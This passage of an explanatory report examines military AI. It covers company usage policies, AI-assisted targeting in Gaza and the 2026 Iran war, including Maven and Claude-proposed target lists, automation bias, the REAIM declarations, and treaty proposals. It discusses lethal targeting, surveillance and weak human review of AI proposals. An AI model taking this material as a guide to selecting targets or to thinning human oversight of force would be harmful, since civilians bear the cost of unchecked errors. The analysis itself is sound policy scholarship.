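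An OpenAI spokesperson told The Intercept that a principle such as "Don't harm others" was broad but easy to grasp. He said the company also wanted to pursue some national security work, including cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, and that the new wording allowed it "to have these discussions". According to Fortune, news emerged within a week that OpenAI was working on software projects for the Pentagon.

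It is unclear how much the old ban achieved. In 2023, OpenAI would not tell The Intercept whether it would enforce the ban, and some American military personnel already seemed to be using ChatGPT for paperwork. Critics were more concerned about what the new wording allowed. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, thought the shift from "warfare" to "weapons" left room for OpenAI to support the infrastructure of military operations, such as command and control, as long as it did not help develop weapons, narrowly defined. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, said the company had moved from a plain prohibition to an emphasis on obeying the law. Much of what armies do in war is lawful, so a customer can obey the law and still use unreliable software in ways that get civilians killed.

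OpenAI has since adopted a more elaborate system. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November 2026, prohibit customers from using its services for "weapons development, procurement, or use" and require the company's approval for any national security, intelligence or law enforcement purpose. But OpenAI may exempt particular partners from some of its prohibitions, so a government can negotiate for some uses that are forbidden to ordinary customers.

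In July 2026, OpenAI set out the basis for those negotiations in *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) and an accompanying set of principles. The company says it will not support mass domestic surveillance, high-stakes decisions without appropriate human judgement and accountability, or attempts to evade the law and its oversight. But it says that targeting and offensive operations are "not categorically disallowed". Google had defended Maven eight years earlier by distinguishing between offence and defence, but OpenAI considers that distinction unworkable because the same operation can be either, depending on its purpose and context.

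Under OpenAI's rule on force, human judgement means making informed decisions about the conditions in which a system is used, including the type of target, the duration and the area. A person does not have to decide on every action the system takes. For example, an officer might send a swarm of drones to destroy any tank within a ten-kilometre square over the next two hours, leaving the drones to choose each tank. The swarm would be an autonomous weapon system, and a signatory of the 2018 pledge could not support it because tanks have crews. OpenAI's principles might permit it, after what the company calls "heightened scrutiny". OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon looks stricter, since *Our agreement with the Department of War* lists a red line against using the company's technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems". OpenAI regards the contract and the principles as consistent, which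 suggests that the contract either goes further than the principles or uses "autonomous" in a narrower sense.

OpenAI's principles are more demanding about human judgement. The company wants it to be "meaningful in practice, not merely formal", and intends to consider whether reviewers have the time and understanding to question the software's output. This directly addresses automation bias, which few government statements cover as specifically.

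Its definition of mass domestic surveillance covers a government's "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring of people within its jurisdiction. This does not obviously cover an army that uses AI to monitor the population of a foreign country, or a domestic programme that a legislature has authorised with some limits.

### How the current policies compare

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, kept more of its early restrictions but made exceptions for governments. An earlier policy prohibited businesses from using its products for "battlefield management applications", which it listed with facial recognition and predictive policing as ways of covertly tracking people. The company later added contractual exceptions for selected government agencies. According to Anthropic's *Expanding access to Claude for government*, these allow foreign intelligence analysis, for example to combat human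 trafficking or uncover covert influence campaigns.

Anthropic's *Exceptions to our Usage Policy* keeps the bans on designing or using weapons and on domestic surveillance even for customers granted an exception. ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026) recorded that in April 2026 the weapons clause extended to systems designed to cause "harm to or loss of human life" and to delivery processes for weapons. In the latest version of the usage policy, which took effect on 12 November 2026, Anthropic clarified that the prohibitions do not exclude any industry as such (ConductAtlas, 2026). An arms manufacturer could therefore presumably use Claude for its payroll.

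| | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text and date | AI Principles, February 2025 | Usage policies, 20 November 2026 | Usage policy, 12 November 2026 |
| Weapons | No specific exclusion | Banned, but OpenAI may grant exceptions | Banned, including for agencies with an exception |
| Surveillance | No specific exclusion | Real-time biometric identification in public banned; no support for mass domestic surveillance | Domestic surveillance banned; limits on tracking, profiling and biometric monitoring |
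| Government work | Google weighs benefits against risks | Needs review and approval | Selected agencies can negotiate terms, such as for foreign intelligence |
| Who decides whether a use complies | Google | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| Consequence of a breach | None stated in the principles | Loss of access or other penalties | Warnings or limits on service |

Anthropic's bans look the firmest as written, though they too leave foreign surveillance largely to negotiation. They also depend on the company's own judgement of whether a contract's safeguards are "adequate". And a company can enforce a ban only against the uses it detects. OpenAI accepts that in highly sensitive settings its visibility "may appropriately be limited", and suggests that government overseers should monitor such uses instead, with help from audit logs and software that detects misuse. It expects its decisions to form a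 kind of "case law", but it plans to share those precedents within the company, so outsiders will find it difficult to tell whether it applies its principles consistently.

### Who should decide

The companies' two main arguments are that democracies must not fall behind, and that elected governments, rather than private firms, should decide how to use AI in war. OpenAI argues that the balance of power could shift against human rights if authoritarian states obtain advanced AI while the United States and its allies lack it. It also argues that decisions about force belong to governments, as long as they are accountable to the public and act within the law.

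Concern about authoritarian rivals is a good reason to work with a democratic army, but a weaker reason to drop every limit on that work. Google's 2018 principles already allowed it to help armed forces defend their networks and train their soldiers, and the Pentagon still had access to the technology after Google refused to continue with Maven. The argument would be stronger if only one or two companies could supply what an army needed, because a refusal might then put a country at a disadvantage.

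The argument for leaving decisions to governments is stronger. Few people would want a chief executive to decide whom their country may fight, and a company that switched off its software in the middle of an operation could endanger soldiers who relied on it. But a company that declines to build a weapon does not prevent a government from building one or buying it elsewhere. Leaving decisions to the government also works only if it has rules for companies to follow. OpenAI concedes that some legal and oversight frameworks are underdeveloped, and that some may have to change before deployment is appropriate. Until they do, the company and its customer decide, and both have reasons to go ahead.

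Critics suspect that companies made these changes more for money than on principle. OpenAI's timing is consistent with this, since it removed its ban when it wanted Pentagon work. But commercial pressure can also work against military contracts. In 2018 Google gave up a military contract rather than risk losing engineers. That remains the clearest case of people holding Google to account over military AI, and it depended on a leak and on staff who could easily find other jobs.

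In 2018, Tegmark praised companies for acting where politicians had not. He no longer thought this was enough when the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum in February 2026 over the limits the company had set. He said that people's safety and basic rights should not depend on what one company decides for itself, and called on lawmakers to write the limits into law. OpenAI has also said it supports legislation on autonomous weapons, domestic surveillance and other high-risk military uses.

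## Which of these dangers have appeared in war?

Several armies have used AI to find targets faster than people could previously check them, and some of the resulting strikes have reportedly relied on wrong or outdated data. Most of the evidence concerns decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons, but most rules under discussion barely cover decision-support systems. Armed forces have confirmed some facts and investigators have documented others, but many of the most striking figures come from officers and officials who spoke to journalists anonymously.

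### A drone attack in Libya

In March 2021, a UN panel of experts on Libya described what may have been an attack on soldiers by autonomous weapons. Turkish-backed forces allied with the Tripoli government had driven back the troops of a rival commander, Khalifa Haftar. Drones then "hunted down and remotely engaged" the retreating troops and their supply convoys, according to the passage reproduced in the ICRC's *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*. The panel named the Kargu-2, a small Turkish quadcopter that dives at its target, as one of the "lethal autonomous weapons systems" involved. It wrote that these weapons could attack without a data link to their operator.

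The UN panel documented the Kargu-2's use, but whether the drone chose its own targets remains unproven. The panel wrote that the troops came under fire from larger unmanned aircraft "or" from autonomous weapons, and it described how the weapons were set up rather than what any one of them did. An operator can also fly the Kargu-2 manually. Haftar's forces suffered significant casualties, but the Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) pointed out that the panel did not say for certain that such systems had killed anyone. The manufacturer denied that the drone had attacked autonomously, according to Shephard Media's *Turkish drone maker denies autonomous strike capability*.

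### Drones that lose their radio link

In Ukraine, both sides jam the radio signals that connect drones to their pilots. The link is weakest in the last few hundred metres, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings. Some drones therefore carry software that follows the shape of a vehicle the pilot has marked and finishes the attack even after the pilot loses the video. Kateryna Bondar estimated in *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025) that drones able to navigate without a constant link hit their targets 70 to 80 per cent of the time, compared with 10 to 20 per cent for those that could not.

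The pilot has still picked the target. But if the marked truck drives behind a barn and the software locks on to a tractor that comes out the other side, the software has selected a new target. The pilot may never find out, because the link is lost and the drone has exploded.

The Russian V2U drone goes further and can reportedly search for targets by itself. Ukrainian manufacturers have been more sceptical of letting drones do this. One of them, Matviyuk, told Air Force Times that automatic targeting caught less than half of the targets because the rest were camouflaged. For now, poor performance may be limiting the use of autonomy more than any rule does. But each improvement in jamming gives the other side a reason to depend less on its pilots, which is the arms race that researchers warned about in 2015.

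### Target lists in Gaza

Israel's best-known AI systems in Gaza are decision-support systems. In April 2024, the journalist Yuval Abraham described one of them, Lavender, in +972, an Israeli-Palestinian magazine. His sources were unnamed Israeli intelligence officers.

Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100, based on how many characteristics they shared with the people in its training data, according to Fortune (2024). That data included some civil defence workers as well as militants. People with high scores became potential targets, who reportedly numbered as many as 37,000 at one point.

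The army approved the use of these lists early in the war and did not require officers to examine the underlying intelligence, according to the extract in Longreads (2024). One officer said he normally spent about "20 seconds" on each target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the person was male. Another source, quoted by Common Dreams, said it took "just a few seconds". The officers knew the system was wrong in roughly 10 per cent of cases and sometimes marked people with only a loose connection to a militant group.

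At 20 seconds a name, one officer could check all 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. If the 10 per cent error rate applied across the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. Checking for sex would have removed few of them, because it could not catch men wrongly identified as militants. The army did not necessarily attack everyone on the list, so these figures are not counts of people killed.

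Two other systems reportedly worked alongside Lavender. Habsora, also known as the Gospel, proposed buildings as targets, and Where's Daddy? alerted the military when a listed person returned home, often to their family, according to The Conversation. An attack timed this way is likely to kill relatives even when the software has identified the right man.

The Israeli military confirmed that its intelligence officers use AI, but said that the output is only advisory and that humans make the key decisions, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2024). In a statement to CNN, the military did not deny that Lavender exists but said that it was not using AI to identify terrorists, GZERO Media reported. That statement contradicts Abraham's sources. Their account is consistent with the claim that humans make the key decisions, because an officer who approves a name after 20 seconds has still made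 the decision.

Israel's use of AI in targeting is therefore officially confirmed, but the numbers come from unnamed sources, and Fortune could not verify them. If the account is accurate, it also illustrates the danger to liberty that governments left out of their warnings, because an army has to collect data on nearly a whole population before it can score the people in it.

### American targeting in the war on Iran

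The United States has been much more open about its use of AI, because its commanders regard it as a success. On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli forces began a large air and missile campaign against Iran. Less than two weeks later, Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs American operations in the Middle East, confirmed that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools". He said the tools did in seconds work that had taken hours or days, but that humans would always decide what to shoot and when, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*.

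Cooper did not name the tools. Other senior officials said that the Pentagon had relied on the Maven Smart System, as Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, reported. This is Palantir's successor to the drone-video software that Google's staff had protested against. It now does far more than flag objects in footage. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes the steps:

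1. Maven gathers satellite images, drone video, radar readings and intercepted signals on one map. Centcom's version drew on 179 data sources in 2024.
2. Image-recognition software finds possible targets and draws a yellow box around each one.
3. The user selects a target, and the software proposes and ranks ways to strike it, taking account of distance, fuel and time.
4. The user orders the strike and watches the result on the same screen.

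Large language models have added to this. Claude became part of Maven after Anthropic partnered with Palantir in late 2024, and commanders could use the combined system to rank targets by strategic importance and draw up new lists within minutes of a strike, according to Klare. The Washington Examiner's *Iran war is a harbinger of future AI-powered warfare* cites a Washington Post report that Maven and Claude had suggested hundreds of targets in Iran, with coordinates. News reports also said that American forces used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, but CSIS could not specify which Palantir system the forces had used.

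American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes this scale and pace as new, rather than the use of AI in targeting. In army exercises in 2023 and 2024, about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq.

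A thousand targets a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. Checking each target could have taken longer than that, because many teams work at once and may have prepared some targets before the war. But the pace may help explain why outsiders worry about human review. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to check a target and that mistakes will follow. Neither Cooper nor the White House has published how long the checks took.

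Faster software has also protected American crews. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that the head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with cutting the time needed to send a threat warning to a cockpit from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A mistaken warning might send a pilot on a detour, so it is less important for a person to check it first than to check a list of buildings to bomb.

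Anthropic disclosed that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military*.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Counts of the dead range from 156 (O'Connor) to 182 (Iranian state media). More than 120 of them were children, according to Lotz's *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (2026). In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission said it had reasonable grounds to believe that the United States was responsible for this strike and another on a sports facility, and that both were war crimes (AsiaOne, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, 2026).

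American responsibility for the strike is well documented, but the role of AI is not. Centcom declined to tell The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) whether AI had been involved. According to Klare, a preliminary Centcom assessment found that American intelligence maps did not show that the building, once part of a military base, had become a school long before. It also found that the site had been added to an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. But officials told The New York Times that the cause was probably human error rather than new technology, and the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* agreed. Semafor reported that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but a reviewer who did not compare them with older images would have had little reason to suspect that the building's use had changed.

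Both explanations can be true. People failed to update the record, and software that assembles targets from existing records will repeat any mistakes in them. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian deaths often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged", and that AI can speed up such errors if it merely copies how the military already works.

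Later reporting makes it harder to blame too much trust in machines for the strike. Three unnamed sources told CNN that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence on possible targets was badly out of date. The warnings were built into the Pentagon's target-development platform, and the commanders ignored them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If so, the system correctly flagged the problem and people overrode it to get targets quickly. The strike would also have satisfied Cooper's rule that humans make the final decision, but requiring human approval does not help much if people can approve a target without first resolving warnings about it.

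### Automation bias

Automation bias, the habit of relying too readily on a machine, can lead people to act on bad advice or to miss something because the machine did not flag it. The second error is easier to overlook in targeting, because an officer who studies the buildings the software has marked as military may not look for the school it has failed to mark.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested both errors in *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Students carried out a simulated flight task that included watching gauges, which they were told were fully reliable. Some students also had a computer aid that announced important events and was usually right. Students with the aid noticed 59 per cent of the events it failed to announce, while those with only the gauges noticed 97 per cent of them. Students with the aid also followed its wrong advice when the gauges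 contradicted it.

The participants were students, not trained officers, and nobody's life was at stake, so the percentages don't apply to a military headquarters. Officers may well make the same mistake, though, because the students had accurate information in front of them and stopped looking at it.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn described a larger experiment, closer to military work. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those with a little knowledge were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew the most. A short training course could therefore make officers trust AI more.

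Neither Gaza nor Minab clearly shows this bias. The officers who spoke to +972 said the army did not require them to check, so they may have rushed because of orders rather than psychology. Training can make people more sceptical of software, but even a sceptical officer can do little with 20 seconds and a long list. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, a British think tank, warned that approval could become "a mere formality". A commander can make it one by setting a high enough quota.

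### Whether AI has made strikes more accurate

Governments justify military AI partly by its accuracy, but the few public figures do little to support that claim. Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts, according to Pentagon data that Bloomberg published in 2024 and Air Force Times cited. In bad weather or poor visibility, its accuracy fell below 30 per cent. The data measures how well the software labels objects, not how often forces hit the wrong people. CSIS reports that Maven has improved dramatically since 2024. It also thinks Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour, but its evidence for the speed is much stronger than its evidence for the rigour.

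In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for Airwars, a group that records civilian casualties, Shabibi (2026) examined the early use of Maven in Somalia. He found that civilian harm rose after the software was introduced, and found no evidence that the software had reduced it. The first Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so the findings do not prove that Maven caused the increase. They are still evidence against the assumption that better software will protect civilians whatever else a government changes.

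Software did not accidentally start a war in any of these cases. Evidence for that danger comes mainly from simulations, including some of nuclear crises.

### What only military records could settle

The armed forces hold most of the information needed to judge these cases. The gaps differ from one case to the next.

| Case | Kind of system | Best evidence | What records could settle |
|---|---|---|---|
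| Libya, reported 2021 | Possibly autonomous weapon | UN investigators | Whether an operator chose the targets, and whether the Kargu-2 killed anyone |
| Ukraine and Russia | Mostly drones that finish an attack on a target a pilot chose | Manufacturers and analysts | How often the software switched to another target |
| Gaza | Decision support | Official on the use of AI; unnamed officers on the numbers | How many listed people the army attacked, and how long each review took |
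| Iran campaign | Decision support | Official on AI tools and the number of targets | Which targets the software proposed, and how many of them people rejected |
| Minab school | Decision support, role disputed | UN investigators on responsibility; unnamed officials on the causes | How the site got on to the list, and who dismissed the warnings |

The share of proposals that officers reject would be especially informative. If they reject one in ten, their review affects which proposals go ahead, whereas a rate near zero would mean either that the software is excellent or that officers aren't properly checking its proposals.

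The Pentagon has been reluctant to share such records. Cohen writes in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* that an investigating officer gave Centcom a report on Minab in April 2026, but senators were still demanding it in July. By then, the Pentagon had not ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told Cohen that the investigation was meant to replace that review. The investigation's findings were still unpublished in late November.

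In some cases, records of whether a strike used AI may not exist. An American airstrike in Iraq in February 2024 killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student. A senior US official said at the time that the strikes had used AI targeting. The military later accepted that it had killed al-Rawi unintentionally and sent his family a letter of condolence. But when Airwars asked about the case, a spokesperson said the military could not tell whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. Without such records, the military cannot find out whether AI is making its mistakes more or less common.

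## What have the non-binding declarations on military AI achieved?

The main non-binding declarations come from the REAIM summits on responsible military AI, which the Netherlands and South Korea began in 2023, and from a Political Declaration that the United States launched the same year. They have given states a common vocabulary, regular meetings and a way to bring the issue to the UN General Assembly. But there is no documented case of a state changing a policy, a test procedure or a weapons review because of them, and the United States and China both declined to endorse the latest summit text.

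### Three summits and three texts

The first REAIM summit, in The Hague in February 2023, drew about 2,000 delegates from governments, companies, universities and campaign groups (Government of the Netherlands, 2023). Fifty-seven states, including every permanent member of the Security Council except Russia, agreed on a Call to Action, according to GCSP's *Globalizing Responsible AI in the Military Domain by the REAIM Summit* (2023). Courthouse News reported that twenty other countries attended without signing.

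The REAIM (2023) Call to Action has 25 points, most of which begin with a phrase such as "we recognise" or "we invite". The firmest is a promise to "work to ensure" that humans remain responsible and accountable for decisions when using AI. The endorsers invite states to develop national frameworks but don't specify what these should contain. They also admit that they cannot anticipate all the consequences of military AI. They warn that armies may adopt it too early or too late, so a government could endorse the text whether it wanted to slow adoption down or speed it up.

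The second summit, in Seoul in September 2024, produced a Blueprint for Action that 61 states supported, according to South Korea's Foreign Ministry (2024). China did not support it (Lee, *Sixty countries endorse ‘blueprint’ for AI use in military; China opts out*). The Blueprint (REAIM, 2024) is more specific than the Call to Action. It lists applications that may need particular attention, including AI-enabled weapons, decision-support systems for combat and cyber operations. The endorsers affirm that responsibility "can never be transferred to machines" and want humans to keep control of every action critical to a decision to use nuclear weapons.

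The Blueprint refers to "appropriate human involvement", including measures on human judgement and control over the use of force. It does not use the phrase "meaningful human control", although Spain's Foreign Ministry later described it as covering that. Its wording is closer to the looser American standard, and the United States endorsed the Blueprint.

The third summit was due in September 2025, but the organisers postponed it to February 2026, according to the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI. In A Coruña, Spain, only 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed the Pathways to Action, Dawn reported in *US, China opt out of joint declaration on AI use in military* (2026). Others joined later, and the Spanish Foreign Ministry's *A Coruña Declaration* (2026) lists 45, including Ukraine and three nuclear-armed states (France, Pakistan and the United Kingdom). The list does not include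 the United States, Israel or Russia, whose forces have reportedly used AI to find or attack targets in recent wars.

| | The Hague, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 | A Coruña, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| States endorsing | 57 | 61 | 35 at the summit, later 45 |
| United States | Yes | Yes | No |
| China | Yes | No | No |
| Weapons review | Not mentioned | Endorsers encourage effective procedures | Endorsers invite states to conduct reviews in line with their existing duties |
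| Nuclear weapons | Not mentioned | Human control over decisions to use them | Not mentioned |
| Outside checks on compliance | None | None | None |

### What the Pathways to Action contain

The Pathways to Action were meant to turn the principles of the first two summits into practice. The main recommendations from REAIM are:

- Human responsibility. States and individuals bear legal and ethical responsibility, for omissions as well as actions. Decision-support systems should "support, not replace" human judgement, and the right degree of human involvement depends on factors such as the context, training and fatigue.
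- Chains of command. States should encourage clear chains of command, so that an individual is responsible for each operation. They should also consider digital forensics and set procedures for investigations.
- Risk assessment. Before deploying a system, states should consider assessing its legal, humanitarian and operational risks, and should update the assessment as conditions change.
- Testing. States should link each system to the particular uses for which they have tested it.
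- Training. Operators and their commanders should learn a system's limits, with a structured period of familiarisation before they use it in operations.
- Sharing information. States should tell one another about their policies, oversight arrangements and methods of weapons review, voluntarily and "where consistent with national security".

The item on testing shows how the advice could work. Suppose an army tests image-recognition software on tanks in open desert and then sends it to a snow-covered town. If the army recorded the test conditions, a commander can see that the software wasn't tested for conditions like these. But the text doesn't require the commander to stop using it.

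The recommendations vary in strength. States should "conduct" legal reviews and "maintain" audit trails, but only "consider" risk assessments and "encourage" clear chains of command. Even for the stronger recommendations, the endorsers only "invite all stakeholders, as applicable" to follow them, so a state could endorse the text and keep no audit trails without breaking a commitment.

The item on human judgement would not clearly rule out the 20-second approvals reported in Gaza. Endorsers acknowledged that fatigue matters, but they set no minimum time for checking a recommendation and did not ask armies to record how many their officers reject.

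The Pathways also omit surveillance of civilian populations, apart from a general reference to human rights law.

Some of the more ambitious ideas came from the Global Commission on REAIM, an expert body whose creation the Dutch government announced at the first summit. States adopted two of its five core recommendations, according to *The Uncertain Future of the REAIM Summit* (2026), published by RSIS, a school of international studies in Singapore. They left out a binding agreement on human control over nuclear weapons, a permanent forum for talks and a central network of experts. RSIS found it unsurprising that states left out the nuclear agreement, because nuclear-armed states don't want conditions on their arsenals. That explains why states avoided a binding agreement, but not why they also dropped the non-binding sentence on nuclear weapons that the United States and others had accepted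 in Seoul.

### Why the United States and China did not endorse the 2026 text

Neither government appears to have explained its decision publicly, so the available explanations come mostly from analysts and other delegates. In *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*, Horowitz and Kahn connect the weak support for the text to a wider split in world politics, especially between the United States and Europe. They note that the United States and China sent much smaller delegations than in 2024.

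*AI Policies for Defense and Security* (Grantland, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026), a student research project commissioned by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), links the American decision to the Trump administration's general policy. It cites the AI Action Plan of July 2025, in which the administration complained that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome" regulations. In *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the White House similarly complained that "undue bureaucracy" under earlier presidents had slowed the adoption of military AI, but that memorandum came four months after the summit and concerns America's own rules.

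The objection to UN control that the United States raised in 2025 fits REAIM less well, because the summits take place outside the UN.

China's refusal needs a different explanation, because China had already declined to endorse the Blueprint in 2024, before Trump returned to office. In November 2023, Wang reported in the South China Morning Post that analysts thought China was more interested in multilateral discussions than in limiting its military options. They were discussing the American declaration, but their view also fits China's response to the summits, where it endorsed the vague 2023 text but not the more specific ones that followed.

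According to Dawn, delegates said that tension between the United States and its European allies had made some countries hesitant to sign joint agreements. Yasmin Afina, a UNIDIR researcher who advised on the process, said that some were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Both explanations are plausible, and it is hard to say which mattered more. But governments were still interested in military AI. Two months earlier, 167 states had voted for a UN resolution on it, though the resolution committed them to very little.

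### The American Political Declaration

The United States published its own declaration on the last day of the summit in The Hague and issued a revised version in November 2023. The State Department called it an important step towards an "international framework of responsibility". Forty-five countries joined at the November launch, according to Wang. They included Australia, Britain, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, but not China.

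The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy* contains ten measures. States should:

1. ensure that their armed forces adopt and implement the principles;
2. take steps such as legal reviews to ensure that they use military AI lawfully;
3. have senior officials oversee systems with "high-consequence applications", including weapons;
4. minimise unintended bias;
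5. ensure that personnel take appropriate care in developing and using AI;
6. keep data sources, design procedures and documentation open to audit by their own defence staff;
7. train people who use or approve the use of AI, partly to reduce automation bias;
8. give every system explicit, well-defined uses;
9. test systems throughout their lives, and check that those which keep learning have not lost critical safety features;
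10. build in safeguards, such as a way to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

These measures are firmer than the summit texts in that the endorsing states declare they "will" implement them, make their commitment public and release "appropriate information" about what they have done. If they had done so, outsiders could have compared different armies' practices. But each state decides which information is appropriate, and the text sets no deadline, common format or reviewer.

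Under the first version of the State Department's declaration, endorsers were to discuss how to apply its practices to their exports of military AI, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *State Department Issues Declaration on Military Use of AI and Autonomy*. The final version does not mention exports.

In March 2024, the endorsing states held their first plenary meeting, at the University of Maryland. It drew 161 representatives from 60 countries, in person or online, according to CISSM's *Global Leaders Convene at UMD to Advance Responsible AI* (2024). By then, 54 states had endorsed the declaration. They planned three working groups, led by Austria, Bahrain, Canada, Portugal and the United States, according to Akin Gump's *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI* (2024). The groups were to cover accountability, oversight and assurance (establishing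 that a system is safe enough to rely on).

The Biden administration held no second plenary. *Framing Expectations for the Fourth REAIM Summit* (Harjani, 2026) reports that all efforts to advance the declaration paused when Trump took office in early 2025. The paper describes the position in July 2026, so the other four countries had apparently not continued without the United States. Harjani describes a pause rather than a withdrawal, and the endorsements presumably still stand. But the Trump administration could stop the work without repealing anything or persuading a legislature, because the work had depended on American officials to organise it.

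### Whether any army changed its rules

There is no published example of an army rewriting a targeting procedure, adding a test or changing its weapons reviews because of a REAIM text or the Political Declaration. Armed forces publish little about such procedures, so some changes may have gone unreported, and officials may have used wording from the Blueprint without citing it. But the Political Declaration's endorsers promised to publish information on implementation, and they would naturally have reported such changes there.

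Some national measures on military AI cannot be clearly attributed to the declarations. France created an agency for defence AI in 2024, but Grantland and colleagues trace it to a strategy the French government presented in 2019. Kenya's Ministry of Defence says in *Kenya to Host Global Military AI Summit in 2027* (2026) that the country's armed forces are developing rules and skills through a new AI and cyber centre, but it does not attribute the centre to REAIM. The Pentagon reissued Directive 3000.09 in January 2023, a month before the United States launched its declaration.

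The American airstrike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi in Iraq shows a gap in the Political Declaration. The United States had issued the final text three months earlier, but its military could not say afterwards whether specific strikes had relied on machine learning. This did not clearly breach the declaration, because the measure on audits covers how developers build a system and does not require soldiers to record when they use it. The audit trails recommended in the Pathways to Action would come closer to solving the problem, but the United States has not endorsed that text.

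The summits did lead to more diplomacy. Their founders took the subject to nearly every government through the UN resolutions on military AI. A total of 17 African countries took part in two rounds of REAIM consultations in Nairobi, which brought in officials who had played little part in earlier talks.

At A Coruña, UNIDIR and the UN human rights office, with help from Microsoft and others, launched voluntary guidelines for companies that supply military AI. According to UNIDIR (2026), the guidelines could clarify what responsible procurement involves. A ministry could, for example, copy them into its contracts, and its suppliers would then have to comply. UNIDIR did not name a ministry that had done so.

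### The argument over voluntary norms

Horowitz and Kahn argue that declarations are useful because armies are adopting AI much faster than diplomats can negotiate. They say the UN talks are moving at a "glacial pace" and see REAIM as a way to bring together diplomats who want restrictions and armed forces that want to learn how to use AI safely. Without such exchanges, each army may have to discover the same faults for itself.

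The declarations also cover decision-support systems, such as those that list targets for an officer to approve. The treaty talks on autonomous weapons barely address these systems, so even if states concluded a treaty, the summit texts would still be among the few international documents that cover them.

RSIS's *The REAIM “Blueprint for Action” Needs Skin in the Game* (2025) argued that the Blueprint would do little for governance unless countries committed resources to its recommendations. Testing a system in realistic conditions requires engineers, data and time on a test range, and none of the declarations specifies who will pay for this.

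The lack of verification is harder to fix. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, said that governments faced a "prisoner's dilemma". Two rivals may both be safer if each restrains its use of AI, but each fears being the only one to do so. A promise that neither can check does little to remove that fear. That may be why so much of the declarations is about testing and training, which benefit an army whatever its enemy does. The declarations contain no limits on the speed or number of attacks. Such limits could put an army at a disadvantage if its enemy ignored them.

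Critics also worry that voluntary texts delay binding law by letting governments appear active. The United States gave some grounds for this worry by promoting its declaration while opposing a treaty. But Austria, a leading supporter of a treaty, helped lead the declaration's working groups and endorsed the Pathways to Action, so it evidently did not see the two approaches as rivals. Russia opposes a treaty and signed neither the Call to Action nor the Pathways, so it would probably still be blocking a treaty if REAIM had never existed.

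### The next summit

Kenya will host the fourth REAIM summit in Nairobi on 7 and 8 April 2027. Capital FM's *Kenya to host global military AI summit in Nairobi in 2027* (2026) confirmed in October that the plan stood. The Kenyan envoy who announced the summit said it would focus on turning commitments into practical action, which was also the aim in A Coruña.

Harjani recommends that Kenya give lower priority to another declaration. He suggests working groups to write guidelines on specific issues, a permanent forum that includes companies, and more regional training. The working groups would revive an idea from the stalled American declaration without relying on the United States to run them. They could start with testing, where governments have the least to lose by cooperating. If an army then adopted a guideline and published its new procedure, outsiders could at last trace a change in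 practice to the summits.

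## What would a treaty on autonomous weapons prohibit and require?

Most proposals for a treaty on autonomous weapons take a two-tier approach, under which states would prohibit some of these weapons and regulate the rest. In September 2026, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts agreed on elements that such a treaty might contain. The elements are not binding, and in November the CCW's member states did not agree on a mandate to negotiate a treaty, a failure the ICRC (2026) regretted. But the elements show how much 128 states with very different armies could accept. The ICRC's proposals go further, mainly because they would ban autonomous weapons that target people.

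### The two tiers

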